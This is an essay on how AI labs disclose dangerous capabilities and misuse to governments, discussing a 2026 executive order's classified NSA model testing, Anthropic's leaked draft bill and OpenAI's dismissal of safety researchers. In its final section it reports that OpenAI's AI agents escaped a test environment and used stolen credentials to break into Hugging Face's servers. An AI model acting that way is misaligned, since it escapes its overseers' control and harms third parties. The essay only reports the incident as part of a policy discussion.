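President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs with industry. The officials involved include the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications, and so has a use for unrepaired flaws.

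Suppose a government defends its elections against foreign propaganda but also runs covert propaganda of its own, and a lab has a text generator far better than GPT-2. Telling officials in confidence would then be the worst choice, because it would give the likely misuser a head start and its targets no warning. Publishing the model's abilities, along with any method of detecting its output, would at least inform the government and its targets at the same time. A third party could help if it were outside that government's control.

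The lab could also choose more carefully which part of a government to contact. A legislature or a standards agency has less use for propaganda than an intelligence service, although either may pass the information on. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, described how differently government offices can behave in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Ball believed it was winding down its use of the company's models. Yet the NSA, which is part of that department, kept a contract. If reports were right, the NSA also honoured Anthropic's ban on using its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. A lab can ask for such promises, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether a secret agency keeps them.

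### Whom a lab should notify of misuse

These cases concern a danger that a lab foresees, but OpenAI also had to consider what it would do if it found someone misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that finding misuse would affect the timing of releases and require OpenAI to "alert affected stakeholders" and agree with them on a plan. They admitted that the right procedure for doing this was "an open question", and thought AI researchers, security professionals, policymakers and the people likely to be affected would have to work it out together.

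Nine months after announcing the model, OpenAI had thus accepted a duty to warn people, but nobody had settled whom it should warn, how much evidence it needed first, or who would decide on the response. Unlike a software flaw, misuse of a text generator has no obvious owner who can repair it.

If a gang had used GPT-2 to write phishing emails in a bank's name, OpenAI could have told the bank, the email providers and the police, who would all have wanted it to stop. If a foreign state had filled a forum with synthetic posts, the forum's owner and an intelligence agency would both have needed to know, but the agency might have wanted the posts left up while it traced their source. If an agency of OpenAI's own government had written the posts, OpenAI would have suspected the same government it would usually have warned.

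OpenAI may have faced a mild form of this last problem when it learned of governments' trials of GPT-2. It has not said publicly whether it alerted anyone who might have been affected.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a recent proposal called the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders. Involving a second branch of government would help if officials in one branch were inclined to bury a report, but the report would still have to reach the department first.

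### Classified testing and Dean Ball's objection

The June 2026 order also set up the voluntary pre-release review. Under the Federal Register text, the agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers and the government can choose trusted partners to get early access to these models.

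All four reasons for secrecy appear in this arrangement. Early access for trusted partners is meant to limit misuse, the terms of access protect the developers' intellectual property, rules on cybersecurity and insider risk guard against theft, and the tests themselves are classified. The arrangement does much to help labs inform a government without losing a lead or causing a leak. It does much less to reduce the risk of arming the state, because the agency with the most authority over the tests is itself skilled at using hacking tools.

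The NSA director also has unusual freedom. According to an analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know the threshold in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that an NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

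The public knows very little about the tests. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the unpublished framework or when companies would start using it. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the government had told CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. The group Protect Democracy requested the framework's records and sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the government had produced 132 pages and described the disclosure as very partial.

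Ball objected to the secrecy on three grounds. He thought the public had a right to know what was happening at the frontier of such an important technology. He feared that a government monopoly on the best models would threaten civil liberties, whoever was president. He also argued that secrecy leads to worse decisions. He called a society "a kind of information processing system" because millions of people work on a new problem at once and their conclusions reach lawmakers through public debate. He contrasted this with a policy improvised by about 20 people, 15 of whom did not know much about AI.

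He had a recent example in the export controls that the administration had imposed on advanced models that June, with about 90 minutes' notice. Ball, an American, lost access to Anthropic's Fable model along with other users, and the official explanation for the controls changed. It was hard for outsiders to judge whether the danger justified the decision when they did not know what the danger was.

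Ball's objection is stronger against keeping the policy secret, meaning the threshold, the companies taking part and the consequences of a bad result, than against keeping individual tests secret. Publishing a test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass it. Ball praised the NSA's technical skill and supported the order's plans for repairing software. He was about to join OpenAI, whose models the government would be testing, but he said he had criticised the order when Trump signed it.

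Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which the government publishes the level of ability that triggers a review but keeps the detailed tests classified. Export controls on hardware already work this way, with public limits on features such as processor speed. Publishing the level would help developers judge whether their models would be reviewed, and would let the public argue about whether it is too high.

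A columnist at Semafor agreed that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and pointed out that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he doubted that the government was hiding much, because the private sector still knew more about AI safety. If he is right, officials still depend heavily on the labs, as they did in 2019, even though they now have access to the models.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* predicts that hardly any other country's government will rely on an NSA certificate when it chooses AI systems. Foreign governments see the NSA more as a likely misuser than as a protector, and they also cannot check a secret certificate.

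### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, relied on third parties to inform the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on their results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

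The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Propaganda and fraud are not included, so an evaluator who examined GPT-2 under these rules would probably have had nothing urgent to report about the misuses OpenAI feared.

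Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that officials had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. The risk thresholds came from California law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but thought the power to halt a model was great enough to need safeguards against abuse. He agreed that parts of the draft could be improved, and said Anthropic would rewrite the section on overriding state laws.

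Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be "the only eyes the government will have inside the lab". This second objection matters more for what a government can know. An evaluator who wants the lab's business next year has some reason to avoid alarming conclusions, even if no single payment depends on them. If the Commerce Department has to prove its case to a judge, it will have to rely largely on that evaluator's evidence.

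Cimino's account of the process is plausible, and companies often send draft language to legislators. Anthropic had been promoting the general ideas in public since June, but those ideas did not show how high the bar for blocking a model would be, and critics could dispute the wording only after someone leaked it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the company's promise of changes four days after Politico's story. The leak evidently improved the public debate, although a lab that expects leaks may put less in writing.

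### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Third parties often depend on a lab's employees for information. This can go wrong, as it did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. That July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

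By 1 October OpenAI had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it repeated that the researchers had broken clear policies, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

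ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the different account the researchers gave in online posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

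The two accounts differ more about motive than about events. Under either account, the researchers may have shared something that OpenAI's rules prohibited them from sharing. A company has legitimate reasons for such rules, since details of how its agents broke into a server could help an attacker, and details of its monitoring could help a competitor. But a company can also use the rules to control what an evaluator learns. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting the public, its business or its reputation.

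METR had already published its report on the break-in by then, so the dismissals did not stop that investigation, but they could affect the next one. Employees who are unsure which conversations with an outside evaluator might get them dismissed are likely to say less, and a government that relies on the evaluator's findings would then learn less too.
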